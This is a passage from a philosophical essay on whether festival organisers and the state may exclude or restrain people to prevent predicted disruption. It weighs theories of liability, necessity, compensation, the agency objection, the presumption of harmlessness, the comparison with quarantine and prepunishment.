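Ferzan's account of self-defence also covers bluffing. *Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) argues that necessary defensive force does not wrong an aggressor who forms an intention to kill without justification or excuse, or someone who, without excuse, does things that he knows may make the defender believe he has formed one. Ferzan is writing about killing, but the account fits the man who wrote that he would storm the main stage. If he meant it, he announced a plan. If he was joking in public, he knew or should have known how an organiser might read it, and he has little ground to complain about losing his ticket. He would have a better complaint if he had made the joke to three friends and one of them had passed it on.

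In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, Walen (2011) argues that the state must normally presume its citizens to be law-abiding, but that a person convicted of one very serious crime, or of a string of serious ones, can lose that presumption for a time. Walen treats this loss as part of the punishment, so it has to be proportionate to the crime. If the loss outlasts the prison sentence, the state may keep detaining the person until the presumption is restored.

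These theories cover few of the festival's applicants. The stage-stormer may be liable on Ferzan's view, though one online post barely counts as beginning a course of criminal conduct. Walen's view doesn't cover the man who threw bottles last summer, because he has no conviction, and Ferzan's doesn't either, because he has begun nothing new. It seems reasonable to scale Walen's idea down. If people can lose the presumption that protects them from detention by committing a grave crime, they can lose next year's ticket by throwing bottles at a festival. But this extends Walen's view, which concerns long-term detention. The woman whose friends got into a fight has done nothing to make herself liable, and neither have the thousands of applicants whose age or home town counts against them, so no theory of liability can justify refusing them.

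Intentions are also hard to prove, because nobody can see them. If a host may act whenever it suspects one, the argument again becomes a case for acting on predictions. Ferzan, in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, tentatively accepts that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, even in civil proceedings. A festival organiser with a screenshot as evidence could almost never meet that standard. A lower one may be fair when less is at stake, but then some of the people refused entry won't really be liable.

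Other people think it is too strict to require that a person has begun to act before being stopped. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, notes the strong intuition that people may not shoot an attacker before the attack begins, even when they know it is coming, and calls the intuition odd, since they know about the attack either way. Hosts rarely have such knowledge about a disruption. A first step is useful to them partly as evidence, and it is also something the person can be held responsible for.

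### Schauer and Sorell on prevention

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that prevention needs a special defence. Walen reports Schauer's argument that the criminal law already imprisons people largely to stop them from committing more crimes, and that it differs from preventive detention only by degree, in its procedure and standard of proof. Schauer thinks prevention might sometimes be the better choice if courts could be as certain of a future crime as they must be of a past one.

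Walen objects that this leaves out choice, since a convicted person has chosen to commit a crime and a predicted offender has not. Schauer is probably right about what prisons are for, but courts send people there only after convicting them, so his argument better supports banning known offenders than banning people with clean records. The case for banning the latter depends entirely on the certainty he imagines, which no festival organiser has. Douglas Husak, another contributor to the book, would allow the state to detain people for traits that predict danger, but only for traits they can control. Nobody can control their age, though the woman could perhaps control who her friends are.

 

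*The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice* (Sorell, 2016) defends preventive orders by arguing that the more serious a crime is, the more justified the authorities are in preventing it. Its main example is the serious crime prevention order used in England and Wales, which can restrict a person's work, travel, contacts and access to premises for up to five years.

Sorell's opponents are the lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner. They accept that the state must protect its citizens, but ask how it can do so while treating people "as responsible moral agents", a phrase quoted in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*. An order that keeps a man away from a place takes away his chance to go there and behave. Sorell answers that the law against murder also threatens people who already have much better reasons not to kill. An order can also help someone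 act responsibly. For example, a former gang member can tell his old associates that he would go back to prison for meeting them. A football supporter trying to get away from a violent group could use a banning order in the same way.

Ashworth and Zedner also argue that the logic of prevention requires whatever reduces the risk, whether or not it is proportionate to anything the person has done. Sorell's counterexample is shoplifting, which department stores try to prevent with cameras, alarm tags and unarmed guards. Shooting shoplifters at the exits might work better, but nobody thinks a store committed to prevention has to do it.

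This shows that prevention can be proportionate, though particular orders may not be. Sorell admits that the law allows orders against people convicted of fairly minor offences who have no links to gangs. He also cites an order that barred men who had conspired to rob a bank from being near bank premises at night for more than fifteen minutes while in charge of a vehicle. In practice it stopped them from going to the cinema. His reply to complaints about weak evidence, that an order requires a conviction, is incomplete because the Serious Crime Act 2007 also lets the High Court make an order without a conviction against a person it finds to have been involved in serious crime.

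### Necessity and milder measures

Most of these writers accept some form of necessity condition, under which a host may exclude someone only if no less restrictive measure would reduce the risk enough. This is the last of Floud's four conditions. Walen would allow the state to restrain people based on a prediction only when the harm is imminent and there is no alternative. That rule is sensible for detention but probably too strict for a festival. Jane's decision depends on necessity too. If the hostel had two night guards and a spare room with a lock, she ought to let the man in.

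How much a prediction can justify refusing someone entry depends on whether refusal is necessary. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the man who wrote about storming the stage will do it. Assigning a steward to him would cut the chance to 2 per cent, and refusing him entry would cut it to zero. If the organiser can afford the steward, it can't cite the 10 per cent risk to justify refusing him, because refusal would remove only 2 percentage points more than the steward would.

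The necessity condition doesn't settle how much a host must spend on stewards. Assigning one to a single applicant may cost £200 for the weekend, but assigning stewards to a hundred applicants would cost £20,000, and that money might protect more people if spent on lighting or first aid.

Milder measures can work as well. The organiser can admit someone on conditions, such as an extra search. A judge let three refused ticket-holders into Tomorrowland this way. Conditions work when the organiser can check them at the gate, but a promise not to drink works badly. The organiser can also put a name on each ticket and have gate staff check it, which helps stewards identify people afterwards and singles nobody out if everyone has to register.

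A deposit gives people more to lose. For the applicant who valued storming the stage at £50, the threat of a ban cost only £30 on average. If she also has to leave a £60 deposit, with a 40 per cent chance of losing it if she storms the stage, her average loss rises by £24 to £54, which is more than storming the stage is worth to her. According to Walen, the philosopher Antony Duff thinks the state can ask a suspect to turn up for trial, and perhaps to put up a bond, while still presuming innocence. A festival deposit is similar, since a person who behaves gets it back. However, £60 is too little to deter some applicants, and others can't afford it.

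### Paying the people refused

Sometimes no milder measure is enough, and a host will refuse some people who would have behaved. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who restrict others to protect themselves must compensate them for any disadvantage this causes. His example is a man with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, so the people who are safer because he doesn't drive must compensate him, for instance by helping with taxi fares. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing, because the ban doesn't put him at a disadvantage compared with everyone else.

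Nozick thought it impermissible to restrain people preventively when the feared harm depends on a wrong choice they have not yet made. Disruption at a festival nearly always depends on such a choice. Even if such restraint were permissible, he held, the people who gain security would still have to compensate those they restrain.

Nozick argued for a middle position in which the authorities may restrain someone, but only if they compensate him. He was answering the objection that they either have the right to restrain him and owe him nothing, or lack that right and should leave him alone. Governments do something similar when they take land for a road, since the owner can't refuse to sell but must be paid.

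Strictly, Nozick's principle covers only coercion, and he would let private owners turn people away without compensation beyond what a contract requires. The principle therefore applies more clearly to the Belgian police at Tomorrowland than to an organiser who declines to sell a ticket. But an organiser who cancels a ticket because of a prediction also protects the crowd by imposing a loss on one person, so the same reasoning gives that person a fair claim to compensation.

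The organiser would have to at least refund the ticket and reimburse any train fare and campsite booking that the ticket-holder can't recover. Nozick's principle covers disadvantages rather than every disappointment, so it might not require anything for the lost weekend. A football supporter banned for a whole season could ask for more. If our organiser cancelled 100 of its 10,000 tickets and paid each person £150 on top of the refund, the extra payments would total £15,000, or about £1.50 for each person admitted.

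Not everyone refused entry should be compensated. Tadros notes that whether someone was liable to be harmed may affect whether others have to compensate them. On that basis, the woman whose friends fought would be paid and the man who threatened to storm the stage would not, so nobody would have an incentive to post threats for money. The organiser would have to decide who was liable and would have a financial reason to decide that everyone was, so someone else should hear disputes.

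## The claim that a preemptive ban denies people the chance to behave

Compensation can cover a ticket-holder's wasted train fare and perhaps a lost weekend, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the organiser decided for her whether she would behave, when that decision was hers.

Von Hirsch and Shearing base their objection to profile-based exclusion on this complaint. Under an ordinary rule, such as one that ejects anyone who throws things, people control their own access, because they can stay by following the rule. Under a profile, a nineteen-year-old's access depends on her age, her home town or her friends, and she loses it over a choice she hasn't made yet. Philosophers call this the agency objection, agency being the capacity to decide and act for reasons. It runs roughly as follows:

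1. People who can understand a rule are entitled to choose whether to follow it.
2. A host that shuts someone out because of a profile takes that choice away, on the ground that she would probably choose badly.
3. So the host wrongs her, even if the exclusion prevents some disruption.

Someone wrongly predicted to be disruptive can complain that the host made a mistake, but the agency objection would still apply if the host never made mistakes. On this view, even a volunteer who had known about the T-shirts in Denver would have been wrong to deny the three ticket-holders the chance to change their minds.

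Suppose the organiser knew for certain that a man would break someone's jaw on Saturday night. Hardly anyone would admit him so that he could make the choice himself. If excluding him wrongs him, the wrong is what philosophers call "pro tanto", meaning that it counts against excluding him but preventing serious harm can outweigh it. Critics of the agency objection deny that exclusion involves even this kind of wrong.

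One such critic, Holmen, considers a milder measure in *Hanging out and sleeping on the ground*, the use of sound to stop teenagers loitering and homeless people sleeping in public places. Holmen rejects three versions of the objection that this fails to treat people as rational agents. The practice may still be unacceptable, since Holmen also sets at least two conditions for any means of crime prevention and thinks that these measures often fail both.

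### Whether the excluded person had a choice

Defenders of exclusion can reply that many people who fit a profile had a choice earlier. Someone excluded for a criminal record, for example, usually chose to commit the crimes, so he could have kept his access by not committing them.

This reply should cover only traits that a host can reasonably expect people to avoid or give up, because people can in principle change almost anything about themselves. A young man could move out of a town whose residents often appear in the incident log, but it would be absurd to expect that of him for a festival ticket. The reply works for the man who threw bottles last summer but not for people whose age or home town counts against them, and the woman whose friends fought is somewhere in between.

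The reply also depends on notice. The bottle-thrower had a chance to keep his access only if he knew, or should have known, that he would lose next year's ticket for throwing bottles. The police never published their criteria for Tomorrowland, so people who lost their place because of an old offence had no such warning.

Another reply is that the excluded person still has plenty of choices. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Someone refused entry to one festival can go to another or do something else that weekend, so she still has an adequate range of options. That is convincing for a single festival, but much less so for the young men in Wellingborough, who lost access to much of their town centre, or for someone on a list that ten festivals share.

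Raz's condition of independence also counts against this reply. A woman with many other ways to spend the weekend may still object that someone else has taken this decision for her by force. Her objection is strongest when the police ban her and can arrest her for turning up, and weakest when an organiser declines to sell her a ticket.

Finally, enforcing a ban with a penalty instead of a locked turnstile does little to answer the objection. A penalty leaves people free to obey or break the ban, much as any other rule does, but the objection concerns the choice to behave inside. If a town barred everyone called Smith from its park on pain of a fine, the Smiths could obey, but only by giving up the chance to behave well in the park.

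### Predictions based on blameless facts

Another version of the objection concerns the host's evidence. There is nothing wrong with being nineteen, coming from a particular town or having friends who fight, so the objector argues that a prediction based on these facts does not justify restricting anyone.

Critics answer with an example. Suppose people have been throwing rocks from a footbridge onto a motorway. The council looks at who uses the bridge and when, predicts more rock-throwing, and puts up a high fence. The prediction rests on blameless facts, such as the number of teenagers who walk home that way, and the fence stops people from doing something they could do before. Yet few would say the council has wronged the people who use the bridge.

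The objector might reply that throwing rocks is wrong, so nobody loses anything they were entitled to do. But the same is true of throwing bottles at a festival. This version of the objection concerned the evidence for the prediction rather than the predicted conduct, and that evidence is equally blameless in both cases.

The bridge example therefore shows that a host may sometimes restrict people because of blameless facts, but it gives little support to profile-based exclusion. The fence restricts everyone who crosses, whatever their age, so the council hasn't picked out anybody as a likely rock-thrower. It also prevents only rock-throwing, since people can still walk home. A council that copied the festival organiser would leave the bridge unfenced and close it to teenagers. The festival's equivalent of the fence is a barrier in front of the stage, which even von Hirsch and Shearing would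 presumably accept.

Someone who gives up the agency objection can still object to singling people out. *Not in My Neighborhood* (2025) concludes that excluding former offenders from housing is wrongful discrimination, and finds the arguments from preventing crime and reducing the fear of crime unpersuasive. This objection is about equality, and it applies even though most former offenders chose to do what they did. *Crime Prevention by Exclusion*, edited by Holmen, Petersen and Ryberg, explores other grounds, with chapters by David Birks on the wrongness of preventive exclusion and Christopher Bennett on what such measures express.

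### Doing right for the right reason

Roger Brownsword worries about technology that makes wrongdoing impossible. If cars drove themselves, for example, nobody could speed, but nobody could choose to drive safely out of concern for other people either. He thinks a moral community needs people to have chances to do the right thing because it is right. This worry could also apply to bans, since a woman banned from a festival can't show respect for the crowd by behaving well there.

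Some lawyers would dismiss this claim because they think the law should require only compliance, whatever the motive. But the claim is weak even if motives matter. Most people never feel any urge to throw a bottle at a stranger, so they deserve no moral credit for not throwing one. A man with a violent temper might deserve some credit for controlling it, but giving him the chance to earn it would expose the rest of the crowd to the risk that he fails.

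Moral credit is hard to measure and to weigh against a broken jaw. That difficulty also counts against Brownsword's side, because showing that bans leave people with fewer chances to act well requires counting those chances. The excluded woman can still keep promises, resist temptations and treat strangers decently everywhere else, and she can obey the ban for a good reason. Brownsword might fear that technology will gradually take over all such choices, but someone would have to explain why refusing a few festival tickets would lead to that.

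This version of the objection is more persuasive for people who have something to make up for. Suppose the man who threw bottles last summer has stopped drinking and wants people to trust him again. They are most likely to trust him if they see him behave well in a crowd, and a ban stops him from showing them. Giving the ban an end date or letting him back early on conditions solves the problem. The woman whose friends fought has nothing to make up for, so she might instead resent having to prove herself at all.

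### The presumption of harmlessness

The principle behind her resentment is the presumption of harmlessness, which holds that others should treat people as not dangerous until there is adequate reason to think otherwise. It is easy to confuse with the presumption of innocence, which requires the prosecution at a criminal trial to prove that the defendant committed a particular crime. The presumption of harmlessness is about what someone might do in future, and it applies to anyone who might restrict her, whether or not there is a trial.

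A person can be presumed innocent of a past offence but not presumed harmless in the future, or the reverse. A man acquitted of a fight in the spring is presumed innocent of it, but he may have posted a credible threat yesterday. A woman convicted of fraud is no longer presumed innocent of it, but nobody has any reason to think she will throw bottles.

Ashworth and Zedner, Sorell's opponents, discuss the presumption of harmlessness when writing about courts that sentence people according to risk. They see a conflict between prevention and the trust that a liberal society owes its members. Requirements such as reasonable suspicion and proof beyond reasonable doubt put that trust into law. Prevention may require officials to act before they have reasonable suspicion, or against innocent people.

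Ferzan considers Ashworth's sharper objection that a government can get around the presumption of innocence simply by passing a law that lets courts impose civil orders. This objection could be made against football banning orders under section 14B. Ferzan finds that people who use the presumption of innocence to object to preventive measures usually mean one of two things.

On the equal-procedure view, the state should have to meet the same procedural standards when it restricts people to prevent a crime as when it punishes them for one. Ferzan has some sympathy with this and so tentatively supports requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in civil proceedings.

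*Priority for the criminal trial.* Only a trial may decide that someone is guilty, so the state may not impose bad consequences for an accusation by any other means. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the presumption of innocence in a similar way. It found that France violated the presumption when senior police officers told the press before a trial that a man was an accomplice to murder, and that the Netherlands did so when a judge ordered a man to forfeit assets over thefts of which a court had acquitted him.

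Ferzan doubts that only criminal courts may judge wrongdoing. Prosecutors in the United States sometimes leave a securities fraud to the financial regulator, which handles it as a civil matter, and few people object. Stuckenberg would accept preventive measures if they are not penal, could equally be applied to innocent people, and come with compensation for anyone later acquitted. Under either position, the lack of a criminal conviction would not by itself rule out a football banning order, but one could still object to a host that uses its ban list to publicly label people hooligans.

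Ferzan also distinguishes two things that presuming innocence could mean for a jury. Jurors could believe that the defendant really is innocent, which is hard when they know that the police arrested him, or they could start from the position that nobody has yet given them any proof of guilt. The same distinction makes the presumption of harmlessness workable for a festival organiser. An organiser with 10,000 applicants can't sincerely believe that every one of them is harmless, but it can accept that it has no evidence against the nineteen-year-old in particular, and act accordingly. Whether the incident log counts as evidence against her is a dispute about inference from group statistics, which the presumption can't settle.

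Some philosophers extend a presumption of this kind beyond officials. Duff argues in *Who Must Presume Whom to be Innocent of What?* (2013) for a presumption of innocence outside the trial that reflects civic trust, which citizens owe one another as people who respond to reasons. In *Presumptions Broad and Narrow* (2013), a reply to critics, Duff accepts that strong arguments exist for keeping the legal presumption inside the criminal process, and describes the wider presumptions as moral.

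Duff thinks a person's role can qualify the presumption without defeating it, as when a suspect has to post a bond. This fits the milder measures that festivals use. A steward who searches every bag isn't treating anyone in particular as a likely attacker. Even if she gives last year's bottle-thrower an extra search, she still trusts him to behave once he is inside. An organiser who refuses him entry has stopped trusting him for the weekend, and needs a stronger reason.

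The more a person stands to lose, the stronger the evidence against them should be. Ferzan notes that nobody thinks the police need proof beyond reasonable doubt before they search someone, so a presumption that applied to searches would have to work on a sliding scale. A host should then need more evidence to refuse someone a ticket than a steward needs to search a bag, but much less than a court needs to send someone to prison.

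### The comparison with quarantine

Bottoms and Brownsword used the example of quarantine to argue against Floud's conditions. Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, uses it to challenge critics of preventive detention. Douglas defines preventive detention as locking up offenders to stop them from offending again, after they have served all the punishment that their past crimes can justify. Detainees and people in quarantine both lose their freedom to protect the public, though neither group deserves confinement and both are usually capable of running their own lives. Critics who accept quarantine therefore need to explain why preventive detention is so much worse.

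Douglas accepts that it may usually be worse, and denies only that it always is. Four quick explanations fail for this reason. Critics say that detention protects the public less than quarantine does, that it makes people more likely to offend by labelling them dangerous, that it carries more stigma, and that it falls harder on the disadvantaged. Each can be true, but there are exceptions to all of them:

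- Quarantine protects the public very little when it covers people who live near an outbreak but have had no close contact with anyone infected.
- Healthy people can catch the disease from others in quarantine, so the label of high risk fulfils itself there too.
- HIV carries a heavy stigma, much of it moral.
- Tuberculosis is concentrated among groups such as homeless people, prisoners and immigrants.

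Douglas discusses desert at greater length. Many critics hold that courts must not impose more suffering than a person deserves, and preventive detention by definition imposes more. Quarantine does too, so these critics have to explain why health authorities are exempt.

Defenders of quarantine might say that courts, not doctors, are responsible for giving people what they deserve. Douglas replies that the limit on treating people worse than they deserve exists mainly to stop the state from punishing the innocent or punishing minor wrongs harshly, and that this reason doesn't depend on the purpose of the courts. Defenders might also say that health authorities can't assess what people deserve, but the authorities can safely assume that almost nobody in quarantine deserves to be there. Or they might say that society leaves it to the courts to consider what people deserve so that other institutions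 can ignore it. That would work only if the courts made up for undeserved suffering that other institutions cause, and they don't.

This seems right as far as it goes, since a critic who objects to all undeserved confinement must also object to quarantine. Douglas also concedes, for the sake of argument, that offenders have done no more than the sick to make themselves liable to confinement. Someone who thinks, as Walen does, that serious offenders lose a protection would find some preventive detention easier to justify than quarantine.

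Douglas also takes seriously the agency objection itself, put in terms of respect. An infected person is dangerous because of a virus, whereas an offender is dangerous because of what he may choose to do, and he can listen to reasons. Locking him up instead of reasoning with him treats him, in von Hirsch's phrase, like one of the "beasts in a circus". Douglas quotes a similar argument by Denise Meyerson, who says that preventive measures against people in control of their conduct deny them the opportunity to choose differently.

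Douglas considers several accounts of what respect requires. One is that the state must never treat people as it would treat equally dangerous animals. That can't be right, because a motorway's central barrier treats drivers this way without insulting them. Another is that respect depends on how the state treats a person overall. Preventive detention can then be acceptable if the authorities also offer therapy that appeals to the detainee's reason.

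Preventive detention may be disrespectful because it rests on a judgement that the person responds less well than most to moral reasons. But courts make the same judgement about people they punish. Douglas also gives a counterexample to the view that predicting moral failure is disrespectful in itself. Suppose the very rich evade tax more than others, partly because some of them are unscrupulous, and the state therefore blocks their favourite methods. The state has acted on a prediction that they will behave badly, but it is not clear that this disrespects them.

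Douglas settles on a narrower principle: a prediction of moral failure can be disrespectful when it exaggerates the person's failings, lacks good evidence, or relies on facts for which the person is not responsible, such as age or sex. Preventive detention often relies on such facts, but it can instead rely on past conduct or declared plans.

Douglas dismisses severity too quickly. A critic could say that the tax measures are harmless because they burden the rich so little, whereas detention is severe. Douglas answers that severity is irrelevant if disrespect lies in the motive. But people reveal their motives through the losses they are willing to impose. An official who locks someone up on thin evidence shows less regard for him than one who audits his tax return on the same evidence.

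The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso go much further than Douglas and use quarantine as a model for how to treat dangerous offenders. Caruso (2023) replies to Kelly McCormick, who argues that worries about offenders' dignity remain if the model is meant as an ideal to replace existing practice.

### From detention to a refused ticket

The argument that people should bear only the burdens they deserve is much weaker when the burden is a refused ticket. Festivals impose small, undeserved burdens on everyone, such as queues and bag searches, and nobody thinks organisers may impose them only on the guilty. A refusal is a larger burden than a queue but a far smaller one than a month in detention.

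Some bans, however, are more severe than they look. *Exprisonment* (2023) examines restrictions short of prison, such as area bans, GPS bracelets and the loss of a driving licence. It points out that they can seriously affect people's ability to guide their own behaviour, and that authorities impose some of them on whole categories of people, or without a fair hearing. A year-long ban from a city centre belongs in this group, unlike a ban from a weekend music event.

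The argument from respect holds up better. If the disrespect lies mainly in the host's judgement of a person, a light burden doesn't remove it. Suppose an organiser turns away one woman because she has been exposed to measles and another because she is nineteen and comes from the wrong town. Both miss the same event, and both might have done no harm. But the organiser has told the first woman only that she may be ill, while telling the second that she is likely to hurt people because of her age and hometown, which she can't control.

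Under Douglas's narrower principle, she has a valid complaint, but the man who threw bottles and the man who threatened to storm the stage don't, as long as the organiser doesn't exaggerate what they did. The man who made the threat has the weakest claim to another chance, since on Ferzan's account of self-defence a culpable aggressor can't object that he might have changed his mind.

Even so, the organiser can phone him. Ferzan would have the state review its supervision of dangerous people at set times and end it once they show they no longer intend harm. If the man apologises and explains that he was joking, the organiser may believe him. The call gives him a chance to respond to reasons, which the agency objection says he should have.

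Douglas notes that quarantine should normally meet the necessity condition too, and that health authorities should treat the illness that makes someone a risk. Authorities can also release a quarantined traveller once tests show no infection, but no test could show in advance that a nineteen-year-old won't throw a bottle. The organiser could admit her with an extra search or a place near the stewards, and see how she behaves.

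## Whether a preemptive ban punishes the innocent

If the organiser refused a ticket to the woman whose friends fought at another festival, she would probably say the organiser was punishing her for something she didn't do. If she is right, the refusal is very hard to defend, because almost everyone thinks it is wrong to punish innocent people, even to make a crowd safer. If the refusal is only a precaution, the organiser can defend it much as it would defend bag searches, by showing that the protection is worth the burden on her.

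### What makes something a punishment

Many later writers start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment. Punishment, as *Legal Reparations* (2014) quotes Hart, must involve "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant" and must be for an offence against legal rules. Stanley Benn, who gave a similar list in *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment*, held that an authority must impose it under the rules that the offender broke. Joel Feinberg, whom *Punishment as Language* quotes, thought that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, also expresses resentment and disapproval, either the authority's own or that of the people it acts for.

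Punishment has to be meant to be unpleasant. Benn contrasted it with the dentist's drill, which hurts only as a side effect. One test is therefore whether a host would be satisfied if the excluded person didn't mind. An organiser who fears trouble from the woman's group would be glad to hear that she had a lovely weekend elsewhere, but a judge who sent a thief to prison would think something had gone wrong if the thief enjoyed it.

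| Mark of punishment | Quietly refusing the woman whose friends fought | Publishing a ban on the man who threatened to storm the stage | Banning last summer's bottle-thrower for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship, imposed as hardship | She loses a weekend, but only as a side effect | The lost weekend is a side effect, but the publicity may be meant to hurt | He loses every future festival, probably on purpose |
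| Imposed by an authority | Only a private host | Only a private host | Only a private host |
| For an offence | No | Only if the threat itself broke a rule | Yes, though against a festival rule |
| Expresses blame | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Publishing the man's name does little to keep him off the stage, since the gate staff can use a private list. An organiser who publishes the name probably wants to shame him or warn others.

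The lifetime ban is suspicious because of its length. Nobody can predict from the bottles a man threw at twenty how he will behave at sixty. An organiser who never reviews the ban either thinks the man can't change or is punishing him for what he did. He did throw the bottles, so the ban doesn't punish an innocent man, but it may be too harsh.

Hart treated punishments in schools and families as secondary cases because they enforce rules other than laws. A festival's bans would also be secondary cases, whereas a police force or a court is an authority in the full sense.

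The woman lost something through no fault of her own, whether or not the ban counts as punishment. Benn thought "punishing the innocent" was a secondary use of the word "punish", since it drops the requirement of an offence. It would be too easy for a host to reply that the ban therefore can't have punished her, and Hart warned against using a definition to stop a moral argument in this way.

### Punishing someone who is certain to offend

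Defenders of a preemptive ban might accept that it is a punishment but argue that this doesn't matter if the person really was going to offend. The philosopher Christopher New gave this view some support in "Time and Punishment" (1992), which started a debate about prepunishment, or punishing someone for an offence they have not yet committed.

Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells New's example. Algy, an Alaskan motorist, intends to speed on a remote highway at 10:31 tomorrow morning. He and Ben, a traffic policeman, both know reliably that he will, and that no officer can get there until hours later. Algy offers to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket today, but says he will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes the ticket, dates it for the next day and cashes Algy's cheque, and Algy speeds the next morning at 10:31.

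The obvious objection is that Algy was innocent when he paid. Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, explains that New distinguished punishing someone for a crime he never commits, which is plainly wrong, from punishing someone for a crime he hasn't committed yet but intends to commit and will, which is less obviously wrong. Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for their wrongs, also have a reason to support Ben, because otherwise Algy escapes punishment altogether. New suggested that only limits on our knowledge, not moral limits, might stop us from prepunishing people.

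Because Algy consents and the fine is small, he seems to be buying permission to speed, which makes the example look better than it should. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman therefore changes the example so that Ben locks Algy up for a night against his will, and still finds no objection that works in principle.

Saul Smilansky answered New in "The Time to Punish" (1994). He granted that Ben could know what Algy would do, but argued that punishing Algy today fails to respect him as someone who can still decide not to speed. Until 10:31, Algy has what Smilansky calls a "window of moral opportunity". This argument resembles the agency objection to bans, but it is about blaming people early rather than keeping them out.

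New replied in 1995 that if Ben knows Algy won't change his mind, waiting for him to do so is "no more than an empty gesture". Ben might even show Algy more respect by taking him at his word than by expecting his will to fail. New also argued that if it can make sense to reward people in advance, it can make sense to punish them in advance, and imagined the Japanese government giving kamikaze pilots military honours before they flew. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) doubts that the two are symmetrical, since we usually need a better reason to harm people than to benefit them. That seems right, because a night in a cell can't be undone and does more harm than a medal given too early.

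### Smilansky's challenge to compatibilists

Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, and many add that determinism would change nothing in ordinary morality. In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky tried to show that it would. If determinism is true and Ben can predict perfectly that Algy will speed, compatibilists must say that Algy will speed freely and will deserve his punishment. They can't ask Ben to wait in case Algy changes his mind, because earlier events have already settled that he won't. So they have no principled objection to punishing him before he speeds, which most people find abhorrent.

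Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from prediction, not determinism. Suppose people have the kind of free will that requires determinism to be false, but the police can travel in time. An officer watches Smith commit a crime next week and comes back to arrest him today. Smith could decide otherwise, but the officer knows that he won't, so waiting is just as pointless. Lake adds that compatibilists can also respect Algy's ability to stop. Many of them think he is able to stop as long as he would stop if he chose to, even when it is certain that he won't choose to.

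Beebee also doubts that common sense forbids prepunishment. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and in the UK so is preparing an act of terrorism. People may accept such laws mainly because they prevent killings, and see the preparations as evidence that the killings would have happened. According to Shatsky (2013), in *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment*, Smilansky replies that conspirators are held responsible for the conspiracy, not for a future murder.

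Stephen Kearns objected that prepunishment might cause the crime. A woman locked up for an assault she hasn't committed may be so angry that she commits it when she gets out. Smilansky (2008), in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*, quotes Kearns's verdict that prepunishment is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody". Smilansky replied by limiting his argument to people who will offend whether or not anyone punishes them first. Identifying them is difficult because, as Tomlin (2015) notes in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, the punisher arguably needs to foresee two futures, one in which he punishes the person and one in which he doesn't.

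Michael Robinson argues more simply that nobody deserves punishment for a crime they haven't committed, and that undeserved punishment is unjust. He adds that to punish people is to treat them as having committed the crime, which is fitting only if they have. Similarly, knowing that your father will die of a heart attack in five years doesn't make it acceptable to bury him tomorrow. Compatibilists can make these arguments as easily as anyone else.

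Shatsky objects that it can be right to treat a dying friend as someone who will die, though she isn't dead. This example helps Robinson more than it hurts him, because we can treat her as dying by visiting her more often, without burying her as if she were already dead. Likewise, Ben can treat Algy as someone who will speed, perhaps by closing the road, without fining him as if he already had.

Kaiserman offers a better challenge, which is that people may sometimes deserve something because of an act that hasn't happened yet. A security guard apologises before searching a bag, as if its owner already deserved the apology. But the guard loses nothing if he apologises and then doesn't search the bag, so the example is weak evidence about whether people can deserve imprisonment for crimes they haven't yet committed.

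### When the prediction is uncertain

No festival organiser knows, as Ben does, that the offence will happen. Suppose that ten men post threats to storm the stage and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing it. An organiser who punishes all ten now will, on average, punish nine who would never have done it and who are therefore innocent in both of New's senses.

New's argument then doesn't help the organiser. It works only if Algy will speed, Ben knows that he will, and ordinary punishment is impossible, whereas stewards can usually eject a stage-stormer afterwards. New's reply to Smilansky, that waiting is an empty gesture, also fails when nine men in ten would behave. Compatibilists no longer face a puzzle either, because without certain knowledge they have the same reason to wait as everyone else.

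Beebee's point that everything depends on prediction holds up well. So does Kearns's worry, since a ticket-holder may cause trouble because they were insulted. Robinson's principles are unaffected, because they never depended on how good the prediction was.

Better predictions would not solve the organiser's problem either. Algy speeds after he pays his fine, but a man kept out of the festival never storms its stage, because a ban that works prevents the offence it would be punishing. If such a ban is a punishment, it punishes someone who never commits the offence, whether or not the organiser was right about him.

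Kaiserman concludes that preventive detention isn't punishment, because there is no crime to punish. Smilansky uses the word more broadly. Greene (2022) points out in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* that Smilansky counts a punishment for a predicted crime as prepunishment even if it prevents the crime.

Greene argues that prepunishment in this wider sense already happens. Suppose John's friends tell the police he is plotting to murder his ex-wife, and detectives arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. A court can convict him of attempted murder. The Model Penal Code, from which many American states have borrowed, requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards doing so, but excuses someone who freely gives up the plan. On one reading, the law punishes John for the murder he would have committed, and the step is just evidence that he would have done it. On another,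 his crime is taking the step with the intention to kill.

Greene needs only the first reading to be plausible, and it is, though John had done far more than any of the organiser's applicants. The man who posted the threat has at least taken something like a first step, but the only evidence against the nineteen-year-old is an age and a home town, neither of which could be a step towards disruption.

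### Nathan on preventive orders and strict proof

State orders are a harder case than festival tickets, because a court is an authority in the full sense and its orders can last for years. The philosopher Christopher Nathan discusses an injunction that forbade six men to approach any girl under 18 in public. The judge was sure that they had invited a vulnerable 17-year-old into their car for "nefarious purposes". Birmingham's council had sought an injunction because it doubted that a prosecution would succeed. Nathan (2020) sets out three claims that can't all be true:

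1. The state may legitimately impose orders like this without strict safeguards, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.
2. Such orders are, for moral purposes, a form of punishment.
3. The state may punish people only with those safeguards.

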